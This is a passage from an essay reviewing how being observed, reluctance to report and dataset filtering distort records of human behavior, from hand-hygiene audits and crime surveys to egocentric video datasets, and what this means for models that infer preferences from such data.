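| Intensive care unit, São Paulo | Share of required occasions, by sensor | 70.6% | 40.3% |
| Intensive care unit, Germany | Share of required occasions | 70% | about 53% (estimate) |

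The figures in the last column are rough. The São Paulo sensors ran day and night, so the lower figure includes night shifts, when staff may behave differently for reasons unrelated to auditors. Rahe and colleagues reached 53% by reducing the observed 70% by 24%. However, they also report 3.9 uses per patient per hour under observation and 2.6 without it, a fall of a third, which would put the true figure nearer 47%.

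The effect varied between hospitals from 4.2% to 65.3% in the six studies that Purssell and colleagues could compare, with a median of 35.6%. The lowest figure came from an intensive care unit, and they suggest that staff in such units are more aware of the risks and clean their hands more often anyway. The large gaps in São Paulo and Germany make that explanation doubtful as a general rule.

The effect also ends quickly. On the transplant wards it was gone within about an hour of the auditor leaving, and in the German unit staff returned to their old rate immediately. Rahe and colleagues conclude that staff already knew what to do and did it only when someone was taking notes, so more training would probably not help. The observer's standing may matter too. The student auditor in their study recorded a rate of 70%, while a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80–85% in the same unit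 over the years.

But staff used almost the same amount of disinfectant each time, 2.91 ml with an observer and 2.81 ml without. Being watched affected how often they cleaned their hands much more than it affected how they pressed the dispenser. A robot could therefore learn the movement quite well from film of the audits, but a model that used the same film to estimate how often nurses clean their hands would be badly wrong.

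### Police officers with cameras

Many people hoped that police officers, and the people they deal with, would behave better if officers wore cameras. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this in Washington, D.C., by randomly assigning 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them (*A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*). Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and the others about 14, so most officers evidently followed their assignment.

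The cameras made no clear difference to use of force or complaints. Officers who wore them reported 74 more uses of force per 1,000 officers per year, with a standard error of 87, and received 57 more complaints, with a standard error of 41. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and neither is the reduction that was hoped for.

Yokum and colleagues consider several explanations for the lack of effect. Officers and civilians may not notice the cameras during an encounter, or may get used to them. Officers without cameras worked alongside officers with them on about a third of calls, which could have hidden an effect, but neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders with phones may already have made officers as careful as they were going to be, so the team looked at the use of force at night, when fewer people film, and again found no effect.

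This last explanation shows how hard it is to find a condition in which people are unobserved. Passers-by in the city could start filming any officer in the trial at any moment, so the trial measures the effect of adding one more camera. It is weaker evidence of what officers would do if they were sure that nobody could record them.

*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 30 studies, most from the United States. Complaints against officers fell by 16.6% on average. Use of force fell by 6.8%, but the uncertainty ranges from a fall of 19.5% to a rise of 7.9%. It isn't clear whether officers gave people less reason to complain or people were less willing to complain about a filmed encounter. The review also cites three studies in which most citizens didn't remember whether the officer had been wearing a camera, and a camera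 can't make people behave better if they don't notice it.

The evidence from other workplaces is thinner. *Body-worn cameras to prevent workplace aggression among ticket inspectors*, the plan for a new trial, notes that studies of prison and ambulance staff have typically not assigned cameras at random. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, a review of mental health wards, found only three studies of cameras worn by staff, all of low quality and with mixed results on violence.

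### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden disclosures

Someone reading an online encyclopedia at home has no visible audience. In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. The monitoring had started earlier, so the main change that month was in what readers knew about it.

Penney (2016) used the disclosures to test for a chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful activities because they think the government may be watching. He compared traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics before and after June 2013. The articles included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban" (The Washington Times, 2016). Traffic dropped by nearly 30%, and by more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, according to Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary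 from the research institute where Penney was a fellow.

Keller's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* quotes Reuters, which called this the "most direct evidence to date" of a chilling effect. It is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because people read about terrorism for reasons that change from month to month. For example, the Boston Marathon bombing took place two months before the disclosures, and interest in terrorism would have fallen afterwards anyway. The larger fall for sensitive topics is harder to explain this way and is the best reason to think fear of surveillance played a part.

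A nurse who sees an auditor does something extra, but a reader who worries about surveillance does less and may leave no sign of having wanted to read an article about terrorism. An analyst who counted page views would mistake this caution for a lack of interest in the subject.

### Pictures of eyes

Some psychologists have claimed that people respond even to a picture of an observer. In a 2006 experiment by Bateson, Nettle and Roberts, users of a university coffee room paid for drinks through an honesty box. They paid nearly three times as much in weeks when a picture of eyes hung nearby as in weeks with a picture of flowers. If a picture has that effect, a phone visibly recording people could be expected to affect them at least as much.

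Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity*, pooled earlier experiments in two meta-analyses and found no evidence that fake observers make people more generous. According to a British Psychological Society summary, one analysis covered how much people gave (26 experiments, about 2,700 people) and the other covered whether they gave anything (27 experiments, nearly 20,000 people). In a separate article, Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) pooled two small sets of experiments on moral judgment and found no significant effect in one and a borderline effect in the other.

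Nettle (2022), in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, replies that the generosity analysis left out studies such as the coffee room one because they took place under different conditions. He thinks the effect may be real in some everyday settings even if it is fragile in laboratory games about money. This defense is reasonable but narrows the claim considerably, and Nettle acknowledges that only new experiments with the right conditions can test it.

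The evidence about bad behavior is somewhat better. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* pools 15 experiments with 2,035 participants and finds that images of eyes reduced antisocial behavior by 35%. The experiments averaged only about 136 people each, and the 35% figure would be too high if researchers were less likely to publish experiments that found no effect. I would expect any effect of a picture to be smaller than that of a person with a clipboard. We also can't learn much from these experiments about working cameras, which give people a real reason to think someone will see them.

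The experiments on eyes are therefore weak evidence about cameras in either direction.

### Getting used to the recorder

If people stop reacting to a recording device after a while, long recordings should be more natural than short ones. The psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues developed the electronically activated recorder, a small device people carry that records short snippets of sound throughout the day. Wearers can't tell when it is recording. Mehl and Holleran reported that, after the first hours, wearers seldom talk about the device in these snippets.

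People can stop mentioning a recorder and still change their behavior because of it. They may take a difficult phone call in another room, or avoid gossip for a whole weekend. Comparing the first day of recording with the third reveals only the part of the reaction that fades. If a wearer swears less than usual throughout the study, the recording will appear to have had no effect.

Hospital staff can keep reacting to auditors for years. The German hospital had audited its staff for a long time, and they still cleaned their hands more often as soon as an observer appeared. One possible reason is that people get used to a device when nothing ever comes of it, but an auditor records and reports what they do. Purssell and colleagues looked for hand hygiene studies that let staff get used to observers before measuring their baseline behavior, and found none.

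### When an audience changes behavior most

Being watched probably has a large effect on hand hygiene because staff can see the auditor, know what the auditor wants, and only have to comply for an hour or so, and because poor results can cause trouble for the ward. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* adds that the effect depends on how many chances there are to observe staff, how rarely they normally comply, and how easy it is to comply. A nurse can press a dispenser in a second, whereas an officer in a struggle has little time to think about how their actions will look.

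Nobody has varied all of these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The evidence is strongest for visibility, because hand cleaning increased most near the auditor and less or not at all further away. The Wikipedia results suggest that people may also react to an observer they can't see if they fear the consequences.

Many uploaded videos meet these conditions. People who film themselves know where the camera is, and half of all YouTube videos last 64 seconds or less, so a parent on screen may only have to stay patient with a toddler for about a minute. There are clear norms for some of what viewers see, such as a clean counter or a kind tone of voice, but almost none for how to hold a spoon. The consequences vary most. A professional vlogger's income depends on viewers, while a video with the median 41 views may matter only to a few relatives, though their opinion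 may count for more than a stranger's.

Uploaders can also delete a recording and try again, which a nurse on a ward cannot do, so it is easier to meet a norm on film than in front of an auditor. Long, unedited recordings, such as a board meeting or a four-hour gaming session, are harder to redo, and people probably pay less attention to the camera as the hours pass.

Whether people behave better or worse when observed depends on what the audience rewards. Nurses look more careful than they are when observed because auditors want them to clean their hands. Someone filming for a prank channel will behave worse than usual because its viewers want pranks.

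## Private, stigmatized and illegal behavior

People seldom film what they hide from everyone they know. A man may post about his marathon but never mention that he gambles. To measure hidden behavior, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on people's willingness to publish it. Some look for traces that people leave regardless, such as drug residue in hair. Others ask about the behavior in a way that keeps each person's answer secret.

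### Crimes that the police never hear about

Crime statistics offer the most thorough comparison, because several countries ask large samples of households which crimes they have suffered, whether or not anyone told the police. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the results of the United States' National Crime Victimization Survey with police data. For 2024, the survey gives a combined 8.9 rapes or sexual assaults, robberies and aggravated assaults per 1,000 people aged 12 or older. Victims said 5.3 of these were known to the police, while the police data show 3.7 violent crimes per 1,000 residents.

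The last two figures should be closer than they are. If anything, the police data cover more, since they include homicides, robberies of businesses, and crimes against young children and homeless people. Officers may have recorded some incidents as lesser offences, or not at all. But in 2020 the police figure was the higher one, at 3.8 crimes per 1,000 compared with 2.8 that victims said had been reported to the police, so sampling error and differences in scope must account for some of the mismatch. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that the two series were close in most years from 2000 to 2019 and have diverged somewhat since.

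The share of victimizations that reach the police is the first part of a crime's inclusion rate in police records, and it varies a great deal by type of crime. These are the shares that Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, report:

| Type of crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
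| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Owners of stolen cars usually need a police report to claim on their insurance, but someone whose garden chair is stolen gains little by calling the police. In 2024, the survey's estimates for robbery and for rape or sexual assault were similar, at about 642,000 and 561,000. Multiplying these by the shares in the table gives about 471,000 reported robberies and 132,000 reported rapes or sexual assaults. Counting only reported crimes would make robbery look more than three times as common as rape or sexual assault.

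The same calculation for 2023 gives a ratio of only 1.4. Victims' habits probably didn't change that much in a year. In 2024 the statisticians gave the old questionnaire to only half the usual sample, and both crimes are rare enough that a few dozen interviews can change the percentages a lot. The low share for household theft is much more reliable.

The Office for National Statistics (2025), in *Nature of sexual assault by rape or penetration, England and Wales*, reports that 14.7% of victims told the police about their most recent assault and nearly a third told nobody. Among those who told someone but not the police, 38.5% didn't think the police could help, 35.3% gave embarrassment as a reason and 30.5% thought reporting the assault would be humiliating. Respondents answered privately on a self-completion form.

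Police figures can also change without any change in behavior. According to The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026), recorded robberies rose by 10% in the year to March 2026. The rise came from robberies of businesses, which increased by 91%, mainly because police forces were told to start recording shop thefts involving violence or threats as robbery. Robberies of personal property fell by 9%.

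The surveys miss crimes too. In 2024, half of the American survey's sample answered a new questionnaire and half answered the old one. The new version produced an estimate of 3.2 rapes or sexual assaults per 1,000 people, compared with 2.0 from the old (Truman and Tapp, 2026, *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*). It uses shorter, more specific questions to help people remember, according to The Good Men Project's *Violent, Property Crime Victimization Rates Fell in 2025, Federal Data Shows*. The robbery rate was 2.2 on both versions. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, notes that the increase was generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report. Car theft is an exception, since most victims report it but the new questionnaire still raised the estimate by about 40%.

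The newest figures show that these benchmarks are imprecise. Truman and Tapp report that violent crime, excluding simple assault, fell 25% between 2024 and 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the fall in violent crime known to the police at 9.3%. The survey's sampling error is large enough that its result is compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 3% to nearly 50%, a range that includes the FBI's figure. Only 53% of eligible households took part in the survey in 2025, and nobody knows how victimization differs among the rest.

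### Drug tests and sewage

People who tell a survey that they use illegal drugs are admitting an offence, whereas victims who report a crime may be embarrassed. Researchers can check answers about drug use against a sample of hair, saliva or urine. The review *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* reports that hair tests of a community sample in Chicago gave considerably higher rates of recent cocaine and heroin use than the same people's answers did. For marijuana, the answers gave the higher rate, which the researchers attributed to the limits of hair testing.

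The figures in a smaller study, *Substance use assessment*, make it possible to separate the two kinds of error. Of 75 participants, 12 said they had used MDMA (ecstasy) and 18 tested positive, including seven who had not reported using it. For cannabis, 40 reported use and 32 tested positive, again including seven who had not reported it. The other 15 people who reported cannabis use tested negative. Hair tests often miss occasional use, which is a likelier explanation than exaggeration. Some of the seven who tested positive for MDMA without reporting it may also have been honest, since people who buy a pill don't always know what is in it.

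Underreporting isn't universal. In *Testing for amphetamine-type stimulant (ATS) use to ascertain validity of self-reported ATS*, a study of young female sex workers in Cambodia, 25 of the 28 women with positive urine tests had reported using the drugs in the previous two days. These women had at least as much reason for secrecy as the Chicago respondents, so legal risk and stigma alone don't predict how honestly people will answer. Trust in the interviewers might matter more, though the study didn't vary it.

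Sewage can be used to estimate drug use without anyone's consent. The body turns part of each dose of cocaine into a residue that passes into urine, and chemists measure how much of it reaches a treatment plant in a day. They divide by the share of a dose typically excreted in this form and correct for the difference in molecular weight to estimate how much cocaine the town consumed. Zuccato and colleagues (2005), in *Cocaine in surface waters*, applied the idea to the River Po in Italy. They estimated that the river carried the equivalent of about 4 kilograms of cocaine a day, or at least 27 doses for every 1,000 young adults in its catchment, far more than official estimates of consumption implied.

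The method estimates how much cocaine people use, not how many people use it. Forty thousand doses could mean 40,000 people taking one each or 4,000 people taking ten. A survey that missed a few very heavy users would count users almost correctly but greatly underestimate the quantity. The excreted share is also uncertain. If it is 30% instead of 45%, the estimate of consumption rises by half. Sewage is therefore better for comparing towns or years, where an error in that share cancels out, than for estimating how many people use a drug.

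Sales records can also be compared with survey answers. In *Everybody Lies* (2017), the economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz notes that American women's survey answers imply about 1.1 billion condoms used in heterosexual sex each year, while men's imply 1.6 billion. The two numbers should be equal, and shops sell fewer than 600 million. People seem to overreport condom use because it is the responsible answer.

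### Questions that hide the answer

In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response, a way to ask about embarrassing behavior without learning whether any particular respondent has done it. The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. It lands on "I have done this" with probability p and otherwise on "I have never done this". The respondent says only whether that statement is true of him, so a "yes" could come from someone who has done it or from someone who hasn't.

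Let π be the share of people who have done it. They say "yes" when the pointer lands on the first statement, and everyone else says "yes" when it lands on the second, so the overall share of "yes" answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

The researcher chose p and can count λ, which leaves one unknown:

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If p = 0.7 and 38% of people say "yes", then π = (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 20%.

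The protection is only partial. The chance that a given respondent has engaged in the behavior is 20% before he answers. A "yes" raises it to 37% (0.14 / 0.38), and a "no" lowers it to about 10%. A 37% chance is not enough to convict anyone, but a respondent may still feel that "yes" makes him look worse.

The pointer also adds noise. If 1,000 people all answered a direct question truthfully, their answers would give the 20% to within about 2.5 percentage points. The randomized version gives it to within about 7.5 points, and would need around nine times as many respondents to match the direct question. Raising p to 0.9 reduces this to about twice as many, but a respondent who answers "yes" then has a 69% chance of having done it.

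A newer variant, the crosswise model, needs no pointer. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one for which the researcher knows the frequency of "yes" answers, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in certain months. The respondent says only whether the two answers are the same or different. The share of "same" answers follows Warner's formula, with p now the known frequency.

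In a list experiment, researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show one group four harmless statements. The other group sees the same four plus one about a sensitive behavior, and everyone reports only how many are true of them. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, about 20% of people have engaged in that behavior.

This method is easier to explain than a pointer, but it is even less precise. If individual counts typically vary by about one from the average, a survey of 1,000 respondents would place the 20% between 8% and 32%. The protection also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, because answering "five" admits to all of them. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person.

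### Checking the protected questions

Researchers usually test these methods by asking some respondents a direct question and others a protected one, then comparing the results. If the protected question produces a higher estimate of something shameful, they take that estimate to be more accurate. Jerke's *Handle with care* calls this the "more-is-better" assumption and cites evidence that it can fail when respondents ignore the instructions.

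Suppose that 10% of people in a crosswise survey don't understand the question, or don't read it carefully, and pick one of the two answers at random. The estimate then becomes 90% of the true figure plus 5 percentage points, so a true 20% becomes 23%, and a behavior that nobody engages in is estimated at 5%. Random answers pull every estimate towards 50%, which raises the estimate for any uncommon behavior. A researcher who expects honest answers to produce higher figures may mistake this error for greater honesty.

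Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a blind spot in sensitive question research*, tested for false positives by asking about traits that almost nobody has, such as having received a donated organ. Respondents have little reason to lie about those traits, so a high estimate must be mostly false positives. The most common version of the crosswise model produced enough false positives to matter.

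In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) compared people's answers with their actual conduct. Participants in an online survey played dice games in which they could cheat for money, and were later asked whether they had. Neither of two standard randomized response methods reduced misreporting compared with asking directly. The crosswise model got more of the cheaters to admit it, but it also classified more honest players as cheaters, and overall it did not do substantially better than a direct question either.

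Cheating at dice in an anonymous online survey isn't very shameful, and people may feel a greater need for protection when the subject is an abortion or a crime. Still, the false positives remain a problem, especially for rare behavior. When 1% of people do something, a few careless answers can easily outnumber the true ones. Walzenbach and Hinz (2019), in *Pouring water into wine*, add that most earlier studies asked only about disreputable conduct, where honesty and carelessness both raise the estimate. Asking about something admirable separates the two effects, because honesty should lower the estimate, while careless answers will raise it if fewer than half of people do it.

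A developer checking a training set against reality can't assume that a higher figure from a protected question is more accurate. A private direct question is usually cheaper and sometimes as accurate.

### What people type when they think they are alone

Some records reveal more about behavior that people hide than surveys do. Someone who would never tell an interviewer about his gambling may write about it every night on an anonymous recovery forum, and may type questions into a search engine that he wouldn't ask a doctor.

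Stephens-Davidowitz has made the best-known case for search data. In *The cost of racial animus on a black candidate* (2014), he measured how often people in different parts of the United States searched for terms that included a racial slur. He compared Barack Obama's share of the vote in each area with that of John Kerry, the white Democrat who ran in 2004. Obama did worse than expected where such searches were common, and Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that prejudice had reduced his share of the national vote by about four percentage points. Survey-based estimates had been considerably smaller, as we would expect if people conceal prejudice from interviewers.

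The strength of this work is that it compares areas, so it requires only that such searches are more common where prejudice is more common, not that everyone who types the word is prejudiced. But areas differ in many ways, and although he adjusted for several of them, something else about the areas with more of these searches could have turned voters against Obama. The data also describe places, so they can't identify which voters were prejudiced.

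Search data are weaker evidence of how many people do something. Stephens-Davidowitz has also estimated that about 5% of American men are gay, partly because around 5% of men's searches for pornography are for gay pornography, a share that varies little between tolerant and intolerant states. The small variation is good evidence that men in intolerant states hide their sexuality from surveys. The 5% estimate is less certain because it is based on searches rather than people. If gay men made twice as many such searches each as other men, the same data would imply about 2.6%.

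Searches also have their own reporting bias. A woman who worries that her husband is having an affair may search for signs of one, but a woman with no such worry doesn't search for "my husband is faithful". People also search out of curiosity, for a joke, or because of something in the news. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) found that Google's estimates of flu from searches were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, compared with official data on doctor visits. Few search-based claims about secret behavior can be checked this way. People also don't always feel unobserved when they search, as the fall in Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures suggests.

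Forums have a similar problem. Gamblers who think they have a problem write on recovery forums, some of them for years, while people who gamble a little and enjoy it mostly don't. Training data from such a forum would include plenty of gambling, nearly all of it ruinous. This distortion is likely to matter more for language models than the one in search logs, because public training sets often include forum posts but seldom include search logs.

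### What dataset builders take out

Text that people publish about private matters must still pass the developer's filters. An early, well-documented example is C4, a large collection of English web pages that Google researchers built in 2019. They dropped any page containing a word from a public list of about 400 "bad words", most of them sexual or obscene.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this rule to see what it had removed. They grouped a sample of 100,000 discarded pages by subject and found that only about 31% were in mainly sexual groups. Other groups concerned medicine, science and law. The rule also removed 42% of the pages that their software classified as African American English, compared with 6% of those it classified as white American English. Such software makes mistakes, particularly on short or formal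 text, but mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap.

Filtering pages by a list of banned words tends to remove pornography, advice on contraception and victims' accounts of rape alike, because they share a vocabulary. The remaining collection has less obscenity, but also less of the ordinary, unembarrassed writing about sex from which a model could learn what is typical.

Builders have since moved towards trained classifiers, which score whole passages and depend less on single words. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a large collection of openly licensed text, used classifiers trained on comments that people had rated for toxicity. Such a classifier reflects the raters' judgments of what is offensive, and may give an angry account of abuse a similar score to the abuse itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text about biological weapons before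 training, using a list of terms to flag documents and a classifier to judge many of the flagged ones. That filter removes little about everyday conduct, but a similar one aimed at drug dealing or fraud would remove much of what people write about committing those offences.

The more thorough a filter is, the more it distorts the record. Removing 42% of one kind of text and 6% of another changes their relative odds by a factor of about 1.6, which is small compared with the differences in what people choose to publish. Removing 99% of the descriptions of an act lowers its odds by a factor of 100, and if the filter removes all of them, reweighting cannot correct the loss.

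Filtering is the easiest kind of selection to correct, because the developer who applies the filter can save a random sample of what it rejects, have people label the sample, and publish how often each subject appeared. Dodge and colleagues, who had not built the filter, did roughly this two years later.

### Reading an absence

A training set may contain almost no descriptions of a behavior because hardly anyone does it, or because many people do it but are ashamed, fear prosecution, or wrote about it on pages that a filter discarded. The record looks the same in each case, so the wants inferred from it would also be the same.

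Outside evidence can sometimes show why a behavior rarely appears in the records. If wastewater contains a good deal of cocaine in a town where few people mention it, they aren't silent because its use is rare. If the developer's sample of rejected pages contains many on the subject, the filter is at least partly responsible. Shame is harder to separate from legal risk, though a change in the law helps. If people begin to write about cannabis soon after their state legalizes it, fear of prosecution probably kept some of them quiet before, unless legalization also made them use more.

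People's reasons for hiding a behavior imply different things about what they value. A man who hides his gambling may wish he could stop, in which case his silence reflects his values better than his betting does. A gay man who hides his relationship in a hostile town may not want to end it. His silence is evidence of what his neighbors value, and a model that treated it as his own preference would attribute their prejudice to him. Someone who keeps quiet about cheating on his taxes may feel no shame and just not want to pay.

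A woman's decision not to report an assault is a choice about the police and the people around her, and it doesn't show how much she minded the assault. An inference method that treated unreported crimes as minor would misjudge the assaults on many of the victims who told the Office for National Statistics that they had been too embarrassed to go to the police.

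## Unscripted video from wearable cameras

Most of the records described so far exist because someone decided a moment was worth reporting or posting. Researchers can avoid much of that selection by asking volunteers to wear a camera and leave it running. They call the result egocentric video, because it shows roughly what the wearer sees, and unscripted video if nobody told the wearer what to do. It includes the search for the can opener as well as the finished meal. But researchers still choose the volunteers, wearers usually decide when the camera runs, and both can delete footage.

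### A rule for starting the camera

For EPIC-KITCHENS, one of the best-known of these datasets, Damen, Doughty and colleagues asked 32 unpaid volunteers in Bristol, Toronto, Catania and Seattle to start a head-mounted camera just before they entered their kitchen and stop it only when they were about to leave (*Scaling Egocentric Vision*, 2018). The volunteers did this on every visit for three consecutive days and recorded 55 hours of video. *An Outlook into the Future of Egocentric Vision* (2023) reports that the extended version contains 100 hours from 37 participants in four countries. Zamani and Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video*, count 45 kitchens, so some participants must have filmed in more than one.

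The rule stops participants from choosing which occasions to film. If they follow it, making toast has the same chance of being recorded as cooking a Sunday roast. The footage also keeps things that editing normally removes. Damen and colleagues point out that people who follow instructions, like the actors in Charades, carry out one step after another. Their own volunteers washed a few dishes in the middle of cooking, looked for things and changed their minds.

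Damen and colleagues also asked the volunteers to be alone in the kitchen and to remove portraits and mirrors, which protected everyone's identity. As a result, the dataset has no couples cooking together and no children asking for snacks. It also depends on the volunteers' honesty, since nobody could tell whether someone had left the camera off during a visit to the kitchen.

After filming, the volunteers watched their own videos and described aloud what they had done, about once every five seconds. They mentioned opening things more often than closing them, even though both were visible in the videos. Damen and colleagues suggest that the narrator's attention had already moved on to the next goal. Complete footage therefore doesn't prevent reporting bias in the accompanying text, which matters for any model that learns from both.

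### Choosing the people and the activities

Ego4D is much larger and has looser rules. Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021), in *Ego4D*, report 3,670 hours of video that Facebook and 13 universities collected from 931 wearers in nine countries. They describe their approach as a compromise between directing the wearers and giving them no guidance. They recruited people whose daily lives would together cover many activities, then asked them to wear the camera for at least as long as its battery lasted.

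The teams gave participants different amounts of direction. At King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, participants chose at least two activities from a list and saw examples of valid and invalid recordings before they began. A team at Indiana University agreed on an activity with each group in an online meeting, helped them put the cameras on, and came back about an hour later. Facebook's own laboratory recorded 206 people for 400 hours in mock apartments and shops, where they read mock emails and paid mock bills. These recordings make up 11% of the dataset and are closer to acting than to daily life, although participants were told to behave as naturally as possible.

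Most teams found volunteers through advertisements, community notice boards and personal contacts. The team in Catania started with the relatives, friends and acquaintances of its students and staff, and the team at the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia recruited people from its university community and their families. Some teams looked for people in particular occupations, such as bakers and mechanics, because their work is interesting to film. Grauman and colleagues acknowledge that the wearers mostly live in cities or college towns.

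Recruiting this widely gives a wider range of people than earlier datasets, which relied heavily on graduate students. But it isn't a probability sample, and we don't know how the people who ignored the advertisements differ from those who replied. They may be more private, busier, or more likely to live with someone who objects to cameras.

### Pausing, deleting and blurring

Wearers need to be able to stop, and in Ego4D they could withdraw at any time and review and redact their own video. The Indiana team asked wearers to choose a part of the home without identifying information and to avoid saying surnames, then sent them their footage so they could ask for cuts.

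The researchers also removed material. Software detected faces and license plates, and reviewers checked the results and blurred phone screens and tattoos by hand. At the University of Bristol, 36% of the videos needed redaction. Carefully redacting outdoor footage could take ten times as long as the video.

Blurring does little harm to a record of behavior, since viewers can still see that a stranger with a blurred face is waiting for a bus. Deleting video or pausing the camera removes the behavior too. People presumably pause for sex, arguments and visits to the bathroom, and perhaps also for things that embarrass them, such as a third hour of television.

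Researchers could measure the length of gaps in wearable-camera footage without invading anyone's privacy. A camera can log when it was off, and the wearer could choose from a few broad reasons, such as "private", "battery" or "nothing happening". The log would distinguish a wearer who paused twice from one who paused for most of the evening, without showing what either did.

### Weeks and months of one person's life

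Recent projects have followed fewer people for longer. *Unique Lives, Shared World* (Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2025) used a private Google DeepMind dataset in which five people wore cameras for a week without instructions on what to do. Each person recorded at least 30 hours, and the longest recording was 38 hours, about a third of a waking week. Phones and pets appeared more often in this footage than in the paper's two other collections, kitchen recordings from *HD-EPIC* (2025) and hour-long walks through cities.

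Researchers trained vision models, each on one person's footage, and tested how well each could estimate depth and match points between two views of a scene. Models trained on 30 hours from one person's week did about as well as a model trained on 30 hours of varied web clips in two of the three tests, and worse in the third. The geometry of rooms is much the same whoever walks through them, so a narrow sample of people is enough to learn it, but not to learn what people typically do.

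*EgoMonth* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers longer periods but much less of each day. Thirty volunteers recorded more than 400 hours of their daily lives, and the dataset keeps 301 hours from 20 of them. The other ten dropped out or recorded poor-quality footage. Each remaining person's recordings span 20 to 120 days, or 1,330 days in total, so the dataset contains an average of under 14 minutes a day, less than 1% of the time.

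In the consent form, Chen and colleagues asked wearers to record about half an hour a day and offered 500 yuan for 30 hours. Wearers could switch off the camera at any time or ask the researchers to delete footage from a particular period. They had to choose which half hour to record, and a walk to the shops is likely to seem a better choice than an afternoon of spreadsheets. The researchers then removed "prolonged stationary recordings" and "overly monotonous activities". This suits their purpose of testing how well models remember long videos, but it discards the kind of footage that people also leave out of their posts.

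In one benchmark, 138 of the 1,443 test questions ask a model to infer the wearer's habits. Annotators based the answers only on the footage, so a model gets full marks for identifying the habits that appear in it. If a wearer filmed only her trips to the library, the answer marked correct might be that she is a keen reader, even if she spends most evenings playing games on her phone.

### Planned scenarios and paid work

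Researchers describe all of these datasets as real-world footage, but they also use that term for recordings planned in advance. For *TeleEgo* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2025), five participants wore cameras for three consecutive days and each recorded over 14 hours. They followed predefined scenarios, grouped under four themes, that included giving a presentation, playing mahjong, cooking, visiting a museum and going on a date. The team blurred faces and removed nonparticipants' speech.

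People may well forget the plan once they are playing mahjong, but how often mahjong appears depends on what the designers planned, as with the Charades dataset. Yan and colleagues say they aimed for participants who would reflect "a representative slice of the general population", but five people are too few for that.

Companies that train robots have a different reason to plan what people record, because they need footage of hands doing useful things. *EgoLive* (2026), from a research group at the Chinese retailer JD, contains 1,680 hours covering 346 tasks. The group recruited operators to wear a custom headset in homes, shops and pharmacies. Each video usually lasts one to three minutes and shows a single continuous activity. The rooms, products and hand movements are real, but the videos leave out conversation, breaks and the pauses between tasks.

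Other robot datasets also mostly show work. In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), 82.6% of the hours show workplaces or trades practiced in homes, and 17.4% show household settings. Retail and consumer goods account for 20.1% of the hours in *EgoScale* (2026). The collection behind *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach* (2026) comes from 14,019 people and consists mainly of fine two-handed tasks such as folding clothes and shaping dough.

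The operators in EgoLive folded shirts because that was their task. An inverse reinforcement learning program that treated the footage as a record of free choices would wrongly infer that people like folding shirts and avoid sitting down. Unscripted footage has this problem too, since people also work for money, but it can at least show what they do when they get home.

### A million hours from mixed sources

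*HumanNet* (Deng and Zhou, 2026) describes a collection of a million hours of first-person and third-person video, about 270 times the size of Ego4D. The largest purely first-person dataset in the paper's comparison has about 21,000 hours, so most of HumanNet is probably third-person footage from the web.

The researchers expanded an initial list of search terms and used it to search video platforms and the wider web. They also downloaded videos from selected channels, added existing open datasets and recorded some footage themselves. They then removed duplicates and clips that lacked meaningful human action or had severe blur, heavy occlusion or static framing. Software cut the remaining videos at each scene change and labeled the resulting clips with captions and estimates of body and hand movement.

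First-person video from the web is subject to the same selection by uploaders and search engines as other online video, so it lacks the advantages of EPIC-KITCHENS. HumanNet's filters also favor activity, since footage of someone sleeping provides no useful motion. One of its categories is "game-character actions", which suggests that some clips don't show people. Deng and Zhou acknowledge that the collection may be biased towards certain regions, occupations and household routines, and warn that its size can create "an illusion of universality".

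Their main experiment tests whether egocentric video can replace recordings of robots. They prepared three versions of Qwen, an existing model that processes images and text. One trained on 100 hours of robot data, another trained on 1,000 hours of egocentric video from HumanNet, and the third had no extra training. A fourth model, LingBot, had already trained on 20,000 hours of robot data. All four then trained on the same 34 hours of robot recordings, covering 100 tasks.

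The version trained on egocentric video matched the one with 100 hours of robot data and did slightly better on several of the five groups of held-out tasks. It also came closer to LingBot than plain Qwen did. The abstract's claim that it "surpasses" the robot-data version is stronger than the results support.

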